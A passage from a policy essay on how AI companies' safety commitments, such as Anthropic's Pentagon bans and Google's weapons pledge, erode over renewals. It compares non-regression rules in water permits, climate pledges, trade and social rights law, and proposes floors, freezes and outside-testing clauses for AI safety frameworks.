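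Google cited a change in the world, as an adaptation requires, but its explanation does not account for the size of the revision. Google could already help democracies with cybersecurity and logistics under the 2018 pledge, and it did not explain why competition required it to drop the exclusion for weapons as well. Five months after the revision, Google received its $200 million Pentagon award.

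OpenAI had made a similar change a year earlier. Until 2024 its terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses altogether.

### Who should decide?

The government argues that elected leaders, unlike suppliers, answer to voters for military decisions. Hegseth told Anthropic that no vendor would hold "any veto power" over the department. If every supplier imposed its own limits, officers might also have to work out during an operation which tool they could use for which task. Anthropic accepts much of this. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations, though the Pentagon may have doubted the latter. Fortune (2026) reports that an executive at the contractor Palantir interpreted an inquiry from Anthropic about a raid as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing disapproval.

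The Pentagon also said it did not want to do either thing Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said the Pentagon had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD. If that is true, the two bans would have restricted it little in practice, and the dispute was mainly about who should have the final say.

Anthropic replies that the law has not caught up with what AI makes possible. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but an AI system could combine them into a detailed account of almost anyone's life. On weapons, Amodei's objection was more technical than legal. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to defence, but said current models were too unreliable to control them. A supplier is well placed to judge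 this because it has tested the model.

Elected governments have the better claim to decide which military uses are acceptable, but that supports rules from Congress more than a clause the Pentagon writes for itself and keeps from the public. Warren complained that the department had not given Congress the contract terms either. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, objects to both sides of the bargain, arguing that states are responsible for limits on warfare and should not leave them to companies. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Until Congress passes such legislation, a supplier's contract may be the only binding limit on uses the law permits.

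### What a refusal achieves

Anthropic's refusal did not keep AI out of the work it had objected to. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September 10 the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work from Claude to other models. Emil Michael, the official in charge, said relying on a single model had been a mistake. That reliance gave Anthropic unusual leverage, and the next supplier that refuses will have less of it.

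Refusing has also become more expensive. A supplier that turns down a contract normally loses only that contract, but Anthropic told the appeals court that the designation could lead to cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Its 2025 award was worth at most $200 million. In the agenda-setter model, the weaker party accepts worse terms when its fallback is worse. Anthropic still refused, but on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum it had published the safety framework that dropped its commitment to pause, partly because rivals would not stop.

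The refusal may still have improved a competitor's contract. OpenAI added its ban on using purchased data for surveillance four days after Amodei publicly used that example. By then OpenAI was under pressure from its customers. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that ChatGPT uninstalls rose by nearly 300% in the days after the deal, while Claude became the most downloaded app in the country. This doesn't establish why the Pentagon agreed to the addition, but the concession seems unlikely without the public dispute.

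The broad permission became the starting point for later suppliers. Hegseth cited other vendors' acceptance of it when he pressed Anthropic, and the May agreements used almost the same wording. But the Pentagon had already made the clause mandatory in January, which explains the repetition better than any one supplier's example. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company, but it is unknown whether the May agreements included OpenAI's added safeguards.

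In this dispute, the Pentagon openly demanded a large change to the safeguards rather than seeking a series of small concessions. It could enforce that demand once other suppliers were willing to replace Anthropic.

### The 2026 terms against the earlier texts

Each supplier has its own sequence of texts. For OpenAI and Google, the first text below is a public policy that predates their Pentagon contracts.

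| Supplier and term | Compared with the previous text | Compared with the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: two bans | No new agreement: the Pentagon cancelled its contracts | The company kept both bans, but they no longer bind the Pentagon |
| OpenAI: domestic surveillance | Stronger than the GenAI.mil terms of February 2026: an added ban | Weaker than before 2024, when it banned all military use |
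| OpenAI: autonomous weapons | Slightly stronger than the GenAI.mil terms: a clause based mostly on existing rules | Weaker, for the same reason |
| Google: weapons | No ban in the 2025 principles, and none published since | Weaker than the 2018 pledge |
| xAI: both uses | Unclear: the contracts are unpublished | Unclear, for the same reason |

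## Rules in other fields that forbid falling below an earlier level

Google withdrew its weapons pledge in 2025 and Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in 2026. No rule required either company to keep its earlier commitment. In other fields, legislators, courts and treaty negotiators have created *non-regression rules*, which forbid a new text from falling below an earlier level of protection or allow this only under set conditions.

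| Rule | Baseline | What counts as a fall | What excuses one | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US water permits | The previous permit | A looser pollution limit | Listed exceptions, within absolute floors | Regulators and courts |
| Paris climate pledges | The country's current pledge | A pledge without "progression", which the treaty does not define | Nothing listed | Nobody can reject a pledge |
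| EU-UK trade agreement | Protection on 31 December 2020 | Weaker law or enforcement that affects trade or investment | Having no such effect | The EU and the UK |
| Services trade | The listed law at the start, or its most open version since | A tighter restriction on foreign companies | Reserved sectors and general exceptions | Governments, sometimes investors |
| Social rights | The level people already have | A deliberate cut | A full justification | A UN committee and some national courts |
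| Rule of law in the EU | The member state's existing law | Less judicial independence | Nothing listed | The European Commission and courts |

### Pollution limits in US water permits

Under the US Clean Water Act, a factory that discharges waste into a river needs a permit, which lasts up to five years. Regulators could loosen the pollution limits at each renewal, so in 1987 Congress added section 402(o) to prevent this. In *Interim Guidance on Implementation of Section 402(o) Anti-backsliding Rules*, a memo from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Elder explains that the section covers two situations. In the first, an official has set a limit by professional judgement and the EPA later issues a weaker national guideline. The second involves limits designed to protect the quality of the river.

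The law, printed in the US Code's *Navigation and Navigable Waters* (2018), compares each new limit with the one in the previous permit. If no permit may be looser than the one before it, the tenth cannot be looser than the first, so small concessions cannot add up. Only an exception can lower the baseline. A regulator may loosen a limit if:

- the plant has changed substantially in a way that justifies it;
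- new information would have justified a looser limit at the time;
- the EPA finds a technical or legal mistake in a limit set by professional judgement;
- events beyond the operator's control make it necessary and there is no reasonable remedy;
- the operator installed and properly ran the required equipment but still could not meet the limit.

A few other sections of the Act allow modifications. After any of these changes, the looser limit becomes the baseline for the next renewal, so a series of exceptions could still cause drift. Congress therefore barred any exception from making a limit looser than the national guidelines in force at renewal or letting the discharge violate the river's quality standard.

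Another clause deals with cumulative change. If regulators redivide the pollution allowed on a river among ten factories, they may use the new division to justify loosening one factory's limit only if total discharges fall as a result. That reduction can't come merely from another factory doing what the Act already required.

State agencies issue most permits, but the EPA can object to a draft within 90 days and issue the permit itself if the state does not fix the problem. The EPA can therefore block a concession in a permit it did not negotiate. But Section 402(o) does not require anyone to publish how often regulators use each exception, so it is hard to judge how well the rule works in practice.

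### Climate pledges that must go further each time

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country writes its own climate pledge and submits a new one every five years. Article 4(3), reproduced in the Latvian legal database Likumi.lv, provides that each new pledge "will represent a progression beyond" the country's current one and reflect its "highest possible ambition". The agreement's compliance committee can follow up when a country submits no pledge, but it does not judge the content of pledges.

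Voigt, Sauter and colleagues (2025) argue that countries are not entirely free to decide how ambitious to be. The International Court of Justice took a similar view in a non-binding advisory opinion in July 2025.

What counts as progression is often unclear. Suppose a country pledged in 2020 to cut its emissions by 20% within ten years, and now pledges a 25% cut by 2035. The new target is higher, but the pace of cuts would fall from two percentage points a year before 2030 to one a year afterward.

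Global climate pledges have also weakened. The International Energy Agency's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* estimates the yearly change in energy-related carbon dioxide emissions implied by each round of pledges. The first round implied growth of 0.6% a year. The revised pledges made around the 2021 Glasgow summit implied a fall of about 1%, but the newest ones imply growth of 0.4%, or a fall of 0.3% if countries also meet the pledges that depend on outside help. Part of the reversal comes from the departure of the United States, whose pledges no longer count.

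No official body decides which pledges are stronger, so the counts depend on who makes them:

- Before the November 2024 climate summit, Climate Action Tracker's *2035 Climate Target Update Tracker* listed 69 updates since 2022. It analysed 42 of them and found that only 5, or 12%, were stronger.
- By the end of March 2026, 104 of the 180 parties with an active pledge had set targets for 2035, according to Hooijschuur, den Elzen and colleagues (2026), in *The new NDCs for 2035*. Only about 15 had also updated their 2030 targets, and they produce about 1% of global emissions.
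- UNDP's *A Decade of the Paris Agreement* (2026), from the United Nations Development Programme, found that 89% of new pledges expanded their measures for cutting emissions in particular sectors.

These figures are compatible, because a country's pledge can cover more of its economy without cutting emissions faster. UNDP concludes that the Paris mechanism is working, though too slowly. Its best evidence is how projections changed over the decade. Emissions in 2035 were once projected to be 20% to 48% above 2019 levels, but the pledges made by late 2025 would put them about 12% below. Projected warming this century fell from between 3 and 3.5°C when countries adopted the agreement to between 2.3 and 2.5°C in 2025, according to UN News' *New climate pledges do little to correct global warming projection, UN warns* (2025).

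But cheaper wind and solar power would have lowered those projections somewhat even without Article 4(3). UN News reports that the latest round of pledges "barely moved the needle" after accounting for changes in method and the US withdrawal. Hooijschuur and colleagues calculate that the gap between the pledges and a path likely to keep warming below 2°C will be about 5 billion tonnes a year wider in 2035 than in 2030.

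A country can also escape the rule by leaving. The US withdrawal took effect in January 2026. That October the UN estimated that the remaining pledges would cut emissions by only 6% by 2035, compared with 10% in the previous year's estimate, according to Geo News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). The earlier estimate included the United States and used modelling to fill in many missing pledges.

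### Labour and environmental standards in trade agreements

During the Brexit talks, the EU feared that British companies would undercut its own if the UK lowered its standards. IPPR's *What does the UK-EU deal mean for workers' rights?* explains that the resulting trade agreement forbids either side from reducing labour or environmental protection below its level on 31 December 2020 in a way that affects trade or investment. The labour clause, reproduced in Travers Smith's *TCA level playing field provisions on labour and social policy*, also covers failure to enforce existing law. It does not apply to social security or pensions.

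A fixed date protects against drift because each new law is compared with the same baseline, but that baseline never rises. If the UK added a week of paid leave in 2027 and removed it in 2030, it would still meet the 2020 standard. On climate, the EU's baseline is its old target of a 40% cut in emissions by 2030, according to Travers Smith's *TCA level playing field provisions on environment and climate change*. The EU has since raised that target to 55%, and this clause would not stop it from returning to 40%.

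The agreement partly fills that gap by allowing "rebalancing measures", most likely tariffs, when large differences in standards materially affect trade. A side can use them even if the other has not lowered its standards but has failed to keep up.

Only the EU and the UK can bring a complaint, so a trade union has to persuade one of them to act. A panel of experts then examines the case. If the losing side does not comply, the other can suspend some of its own obligations. *When Internal Politics Meet External Duties* (Akdogan, 2026) notes that this goes further than most earlier EU agreements, under which panels could only make recommendations.

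The condition about trade is the main obstacle. In a dispute decided in 2017 under a Central American trade agreement, the United States complained that Guatemala had not enforced court orders protecting workers. The panel agreed that Guatemala had failed to enforce some orders, but asked whether those failures had given exporters a competitive advantage. For shipping companies at one port, the US would have had to prove that the companies saved money and passed enough of it on to exporters. It proved an advantage for only one employer, a clothing manufacturer whose workers could not organise for a substantial period. The US lost because that agreement required a "sustained or recurring" failure that affected trade.

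The EU-UK clause does not require a recurring failure. Ortino (2022), in *Protecting Workers' Rights using the EU UK TCA*, a study for the British trade union federation, concludes that a single breach could be enough if someone can prove its effect on trade or investment. No panel has tested this. The EU raised concerns about a 2023 British law that let employers require some staff to work during strikes, but the UK later repealed it.

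Akdogan argues that the EU could be breaking similar promises in its own trade agreements by delaying rules against deforestation and weakening a nature restoration law, and that the debate inside the EU has largely ignored this. The strength of the argument depends on the wording of each agreement, since some require a result and others only an effort.

### Standstill and ratchet clauses in services trade

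Agreements on services protect foreign companies' access to a market, so their non-regression clauses can prevent a government from tightening regulation. Under the EU's agreement with Canada, for example, each side lists existing laws that treat foreign companies less favourably than the agreement would otherwise require. A standstill clause lets a government keep these laws but not make them more restrictive than they were at the start. Under a ratchet clause, a government that relaxes one of these laws cannot later tighten it again.

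Suppose a law limits foreign ownership of clinics to 30% when an agreement begins. The government raises the limit to 60%, then wants to lower it to 40%. A standstill clause would allow this because 40% is still above the original 30%, but a ratchet clause would forbid it because the limit had already risen to 60%.

Governments can exempt whole sectors from both clauses by reserving the right to restrict them later, and general exceptions cover aims such as public health. Other governments enforce the clauses through arbitration, and some agreements let investors bring claims under similar investment rules.

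Two oil companies sued Canada under the North American Free Trade Agreement after a Canadian board required them in 2004 to spend set amounts on research and training in Newfoundland and Labrador. Canada replied that it had listed the law behind the requirement as exempt. In 2012 a majority of the tribunal held that the new spending rules went beyond what the listing protected, and the tribunal later ordered Canada to pay about C$17 million. The tribunal based its decision on the scope of the listing, not on the ratchet. The case still shows that a baseline can be much harder to ignore than the Paris Agreement's when investors have a right to sue.

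### Backward steps in social rights

The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a UN treaty from 1966, commits governments to realise rights such as health care and housing progressively, as far as their resources allow. In 1990 the committee that monitors the treaty concluded that a government must fully justify any deliberate backward step. To do so, it has to take account of all the rights in the treaty and show that it made full use of its resources. A government might therefore defend a cut in one benefit by showing that it needed the money for basic health care.

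The committee reviews governments' reports and hears complaints from individuals in countries that accept the procedure, but it cannot force a government to reverse a cut, as national courts sometimes can. In 2009, during a deep recession, Latvia's parliament reduced state pensions by 10%, and by 70% for pensioners who worked. The Constitutional Court struck down the cuts that December because parliament had not properly considered gentler alternatives, and held that commitments to international lenders could not by themselves justify the cuts. The court applied Latvia's constitution, not the UN treaty, but required a similar kind of justification.

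In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint by Greek public employees about cuts to their pay and pensions, giving the government wide discretion during the debt crisis. The case concerned the right to property, which offers weaker protection against cuts in benefits.

### The Repubblika ruling

The EU examines a country's courts before admitting it, but has struggled to enforce the same standards afterwards. *Opening the door to solving the 'Copenhagen dilemma'?* (2021) describes the EU Court of Justice's 2021 ruling in *Repubblika v Il-Prim Ministru* as a possible solution.

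Repubblika, a Maltese association, challenged the prime minister's power over the appointment of judges. The EU Court of Justice reasoned that countries commit to the EU's values, including the rule of law, when they join, and must respect those values to enjoy the rights of membership. It concluded that a member state cannot change its laws in a way that reduces protection of the rule of law, and it listed no exceptions.

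Malta won the case. When Malta joined the EU in 2004, its prime minister could choose any candidate who met the constitution's basic requirements. A 2016 reform improved on those rules by adding an independent committee to assess candidates. The prime minister could still choose someone the committee had not recommended, but had to explain why to parliament.

The Court also asked whether the current system gave people legitimate reasons to doubt the judges' independence, and found that it did not, provided that the prime minister departed from the committee's advice only in exceptional circumstances. This second test matters for a country that joined with weak rules, because almost any reform would improve on them. Like the essential equivalence test for data transfers, it does not depend on what the earlier text allowed.

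Three months later the Court applied the non-regression rule against Poland's disciplinary system for judges. Poland did not fully comply, and in October 2021 the Court imposed a penalty of €1 million a day in a related case. Poland abolished the disputed disciplinary chamber the following year, though critics said its replacement was not independent enough.

### Promising little at first

If a promise is hard to withdraw, a cautious party will promise less. *Antibacksliding*, an article on the Clean Water Act, advises companies to be wary of the limits they accept, because a permit resembles a contract. Countries may be similarly cautious in their climate pledges. Hooijschuur and colleagues find that China, India and Russia have pledged less than their current policies would probably achieve, though they warn that such projections are very uncertain. Such a country can strengthen its next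 pledge without changing its policies.

Other countries have made themselves easier to hold to account. The UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) found that 89% of the first 64 parties to submit new pledges set targets for their whole economy, up from 81% in their previous pledges. Barbados did so and promised to pay for 65% of its emission cuts itself, up from 50%. The non-regression rule evidently did not deter these governments from pledging more, perhaps because nobody can penalise them for missing a target.

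A rule can reduce the incentive to make a low first promise by adding a standard that does not depend on past promises. The Clean Water Act does this with national guidelines. The Paris Agreement's "highest possible ambition" could have a similar effect. In *The 'Highest Possible Ambition' on Climate Change Mitigation as a Legal Standard*, Mayer (2024) considers what it would mean to take the phrase seriously. But governments can argue indefinitely about what was possible, so compliance is harder to check than with a guideline that a factory can measure itself against.

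### Keeping the text and cutting enforcement

*Preferential Trade and Investment Agreements and Labour* identifies two ways a government can fall below existing labour standards, by changing the law or by failing to enforce it. Section 402(o) addresses only the first, because it covers pollution limits but not the number of inspections. A state could keep a strict limit in every permit and stop checking whether factories meet it.

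The EU-UK agreement explicitly covers poor enforcement, so drafters can anticipate the problem, but poor enforcement is harder to prove than a change in the law. Anyone can compare two laws, whereas in the Guatemalan case the US needed evidence about individual employers' costs, much of which the employers held. The panel's finding on the clothing manufacturer shows that proof is possible, at least when the benefit to an employer is obvious.

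### Preserving a mistake

Early rules are often poor, and a strict ban on weakening them would make their errors permanent. Section 402(o) makes exceptions for technical mistakes and new information, but it does not count revised test methods as new information. If a better test showed that a pollutant was less harmful than officials thought, that by itself would not justify a looser limit under this exception. A ratchet clause creates a similar risk for a government that opens a market as an experiment, because the government may be unable to restore the old restrictions if the experiment fails.

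Non-regression rules can still allow change. Malta replaced an appointment procedure that dated from 1964, and the Court allowed it because the new procedure strengthened judicial independence. Social rights law goes further and lets a government weaken one protection for the sake of another. This flexibility makes the rule less predictable because the outcome depends on how closely a court examines the government's reasons. Latvia's court demanded evidence that parliament had looked for alternatives, so parliament could correct a real mistake but had to show why any cut was necessary.

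## How AI agreements could fix their baseline

Latvia's parliament could cut pensions only if it had properly considered gentler alternatives. An AI company can weaken its safety framework with much less justification. California and New York require it to publish the new text with a reason for the change, and the EU's code of practice requires it to tell a regulator, but none of them requires it to ask permission.

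### What the current rules require

*California SB 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies that earn more than $500 million a year and train a model with over 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. After a material change, the company has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so a weaker framework can take effect before the public learns of it. The law does not define an adequate justification, but it forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

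The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. But a company that amends the framework first has not violated it. The fine also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less, and the law sets no minimum standard to prevent that. A California State Assembly committee noted that an earlier version of the bill prescribed no particular standards for the companies' plans.

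The 30-day rule may not even cover a company's best-known promises. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. If that is the only document the law covers, Anthropic can change its Responsible Scaling Policy without triggering the rule.

New York's law has the same yearly review and 30-day rule, almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul opened the final talks with a near copy of California's text in place of the bill legislators had passed, and legislators then negotiated some stricter terms back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that Hochul signed the final version in March 2026 and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*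 also creates a state office that may require companies to send it their frameworks, but the act does not expressly let the office reject them.

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, and developers of general-purpose models may comply with the AI Act in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The part on severe risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires companies to record in a changelog how and why they updated their frameworks. A company must give the EU's AI Office the full text within five business days of confirming an update, but the public gets at most a summary. "Confirmed" means only that the company has completed its own approval procedure.

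The code does set a standard for content. A framework must be at least "state-of-the-art", which the code defines as the forefront of research and practice, beyond what providers already accept as best practice. This standard need not fall when competitors weaken their safeguards. The code also has no clause like OpenAI's, which lets the company reduce its safeguards because a rival has weaker ones. The nearest provision exempts a model from the security duties if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download, since stealing the weaker model would add little danger.

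The AI Act's review clause, set out in the European Commission's *Article 112*, requires the Commission to consider every year whether to amend the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. The Commission must also publish a report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that, with proposed amendments where appropriate. The clause does not require the Commission to compare its proposals with the 2024 text. More than three years before the first report was due, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, which the clause did not prevent.

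| When a safeguard is weakened | Notice | Reasons | Outside approval | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | To the public, within 30 days | A published justification | None | None |
| RAISE Act | To the public, within 30 days | A published justification | None | None |
| EU code | To the AI Office, within 5 business days | A changelog | None | The state of the art |
| AI Act | Public legislative process | Given with the proposal | Parliament and Council | None in the review clause |

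### Two comparisons for every draft

Drafters could print each new text with two comparisons, one to the previous version and one to the first. New York's RAISE Act shows why a single comparison can mislead. The act is stricter than California's law in some respects, such as requiring companies to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, but it is weaker than New York's own earlier versions. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act omits the outside audits in earlier drafts. The last amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

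A second comparison takes little work if the old texts remain available, but SB 53 does not expressly require companies to keep superseded frameworks online. The comparison also only informs people, and information alone would not have stopped Quinn's self-torturer.

### Floors, defaults and expiry dates

The first agreement can set a floor, a level of protection that no renewal may go below unless a larger majority, or a body outside the negotiation, consents. Anthropic's promise to maintain its ASL-3 protections resembles a floor, but the company can amend it alone. Williams and Freund propose a more modest check, requiring Anthropic's board to approve the deployment of any model above a certain capability level. That would make senior people answerable for a risky release, though the board is not really an outside body.

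Parties who know that minimum safeguards will be hard to weaken later may agree to weak ones at the start. An outside body can also lose its independence, as the Federal Trade Commission did in 2026.

The parties can also settle in advance what happens if they fail to agree. If the old safeguards continue, nobody can weaken them by stalling, but a party that benefits from outdated terms can stall to keep them. A much harsher default, such as withdrawing every AI model from use, could push the parties to accept a poor deal, as Romer and Rosenthal's model predicts.

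An expiry date puts the burden on whoever needs the renewal. When the AI companies' pledge to protect elections expired in 2024, its supporters would have had to win a new one. If a permission to operate expires instead, the operator has to apply for a new one. New York's law includes a limited requirement of this kind. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years. The statement covers little more than ownership and contact details, and the penalty for lacking one is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed, which is very little for such a company. But legislators could attach safety conditions to the same renewal.

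Few officials would let the permission for a widely used model lapse, so a deadline of this kind could produce a series of short extensions, as happened with Section 702. The deadline would be more credible if only the permission to release new models expired, because existing customers would lose nothing.

### Reasons, review and timing

The "justification" that California's SB 53 requires could be a single sentence. A stricter rule would make the company list each safeguard it had weakened, cite the evidence for the change and state what evidence would have led it to keep the safeguard. Anthropic would not have met that standard in May 2025, when it excluded more insiders from the threats its security rules cover, because it cited no new evidence. The evidence would be hard to check because companies hold most of it and may redact it. However, SB 53 requires them to describe what they redact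 and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could check it later.

Independent review would be more useful before a change takes effect than afterwards. An evaluator would publish an opinion on any weaker text before it applied, while stricter terms could apply at once. If the company and the evaluator disagreed about whether a change weakened a safeguard, the old wording would stay until the review was complete. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's objection that no well-established organisations exist to broadly review its Risk Reports. They reply that the company could help create such organisations by committing to work with them. The same shortage of reviewers would affect reviews of amendments.

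Agreements could also include a freeze that forbids a company from weakening a threshold, or the protections attached to it, shortly before or after a system reaches it. Anthropic, for example, narrowed both its security standard and its threshold for automated research when its models were at or near the relevant level.

Someone has to decide when the freeze begins. The EU code already requires companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far, so the freeze could start a year before the earliest date in that estimate. A company might respond by forecasting a later date or delaying its announcement that a model had crossed the threshold, so an outside evaluator would need to check both. The freeze would also need an exception for a threshold that proves wrong, since people are most likely to discover the error when a model gets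 close to the threshold.

California law already requires published reasons, and New York's disclosure statement is a weak form of expiring permission. None of the four instruments requires a comparison with the first text, a floor that only outsiders can lower, advance review of amendments or a freeze. The effect of these measures on AI companies is therefore untested, even if similar rules work well for pollution permits.

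### An outside-testing clause through three renewals

The EU code requires independent evaluators to test new models, with two exceptions. A company may proceed without them if it cannot find qualified ones after an early search, though it must account for the added uncertainty. It may also skip outside testing if the new model is similarly safe to an earlier "reference" model. When comparing the two, it may ignore minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk.

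The second exception could allow drift because the code does not expressly require outsiders to have tested the reference model. A company could therefore compare each model with a slightly less capable predecessor, and the minor increases could add up over several models.

Suppose that a government and several developers write a stricter clause in 2027 and renew it every two years, the interval that the chairs who led the drafting of the EU chapter recommend for updating it. The clause has four parts:

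1. **Rule.** Independent evaluators test every new model for 20 business days before its release.
2. **Floor.** No renewal may shorten the test.
3. **Exception for new evidence.** An outside review body may allow a shorter test if trials show that it finds at least 95% of the serious flaws that the 20-day test finds. The body repeats the trials on recent models at each renewal.
4. **Default.** If the parties cannot agree, the test then in use continues to apply to new models, as long as it still meets the 95% standard.

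| Renewal | Proposed test | Flaws found per 100 found in 20 days | Compared with the last text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 15 days | 96 | 96% | Allowed |
| 2031 | 10 days | 92 | 96% | Refused, so the 15-day test continues |
| 2033 | 15 days, unchanged | 88 | 100% | The test returns to 20 days |

In 2029 better software lets the evaluators work faster, and the shorter test passes. Two years later the developers ask for 10 days. The 10-day test finds 92 flaws, compared with 96 for the 15-day test. That is 96% as many, so it would pass if the review body compared it only with the last text, but it fails when compared with the original test. If each renewed test had to find only 95% as many flaws as the previous one, three renewals could reduce the number found to 86% of the original (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95).

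In 2033 the developers ask for no change. But the newest models carry out tasks that last for days, and some of their flaws appear late. The 15-day test now misses 12 flaws in every 100, up from 4 in 2029, although its terms have not changed. The exception no longer applies, so the 20-day test returns without a vote. The floor only keeps the standard from falling, so if the government wants a 30-day test, it still has to persuade the developers.

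The clause also has weaknesses. In a trial with only 100 flaws, chance could move the result by about four percentage points either way, so a score of 96 is not reliably better than 95. Reducing that margin to one point would take about 1,500 flaws, and evaluators may never find that many. The clause should therefore keep the longer test whenever the result is uncertain, which would probably have delayed the change in 2029. If too few evaluators are available, the clause blocks releases that the EU code would allow, and developers would then press the government to accept less qualified evaluators.

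### When the measure goes out of date

By 2033 the 20-day test might be a poor measure, because evaluators designed it for the models of 2027. Critics of fixed baselines can point to the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, which began to go out of date almost at once. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The chairs of the EU chapter assumed when writing it that 5 to 15 companies would be subject to its duties. When the Commission published the chapter in 2025, the chairs warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, many of them far from the most advanced.

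A computing threshold can also cover too little. As training becomes more efficient, a developer can build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations and stay below the threshold. A rule against ever raising or replacing the threshold would then burden harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Williams and Freund argue more broadly that current safety frameworks will not remain fit for purpose, and that the industry should not settle on one approach too early.

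This is a good reason to let measures change, but it does not show that protection has to fall when they do. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would look like a weakening, but it would not reduce safety if it still covered every dangerous model. An agreement can allow for this by requiring a fixed level of protection and leaving the method open.

| | Fixing the measure | Fixing the level of protection |
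|---|---|---|
| Example | 20 days of outside testing | Tests that find at least 95% of the flaws found by the original |
| Checking compliance | Easy: count the days | Hard: run trials or rely on expert judgement |
| When technology changes | The measure may become useless or needlessly costly | The method can change with it |
| Likely failure | The text stays the same while protection falls | Someone accepts a weaker method as equivalent |

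California's law sets a fixed number but requires regular reviews of it. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and the legislature decides. SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state body update the definition of a covered model itself, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Updates would have been faster, but the body could also have narrowed the law without a vote by the legislature.

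### Who judges equivalence

Under the EU code, a company may replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the substitution in a report to the AI Office. The company is therefore the first to judge whether the new measure is equivalent. It knows its systems best, but it also gains the most from a lenient judgment.

In California, a public office may accept a federal rule in place of the state's, but only for incident reports. The federal rule must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's, and the office must withdraw its acceptance if that stops being true. Even for deadlines, which are easy to compare, the answer depends on the baseline. A federal deadline of ten days would be stricter than California's 15 days but looser than New York's 72 hours.

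The Commission will decide which of the AI Act's duties product safety law can replace, so it will have to judge whether the two are equivalent. The European Parliament and Council require the product law to protect people at least as well as the specific duty it replaces, which leaves less room for trade-offs than the ban on reducing the "overall" level of protection would alone. But the Commission is not a neutral judge, because it proposed the amendments that loosened the Act. It may also lack the staff. The chairs of the EU chapter wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and warned that nobody at the AI Office was assigned to follow the latest developments.

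Courts are more independent but slow, as the long life of Safe Harbor showed. A workable arrangement would probably have independent evaluators run the old and new measures side by side, have a regulator decide whether the new one was as good, and let a court hear challenges. The old measure would stay in force until the regulator decided. In urgent cases, the regulator could allow a temporary change that ended automatically unless a full review confirmed it.

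An agreement also has to fix the level of protection. The EU code lets each company define and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a company could relax its criteria and then show that a new measure meets them. In the invented clause, the original 20-day test prevents this for the flaws it can detect. It gives no baseline for dangers that nobody was testing for in 2027, so the parties would have to negotiate safeguards against those from scratch.
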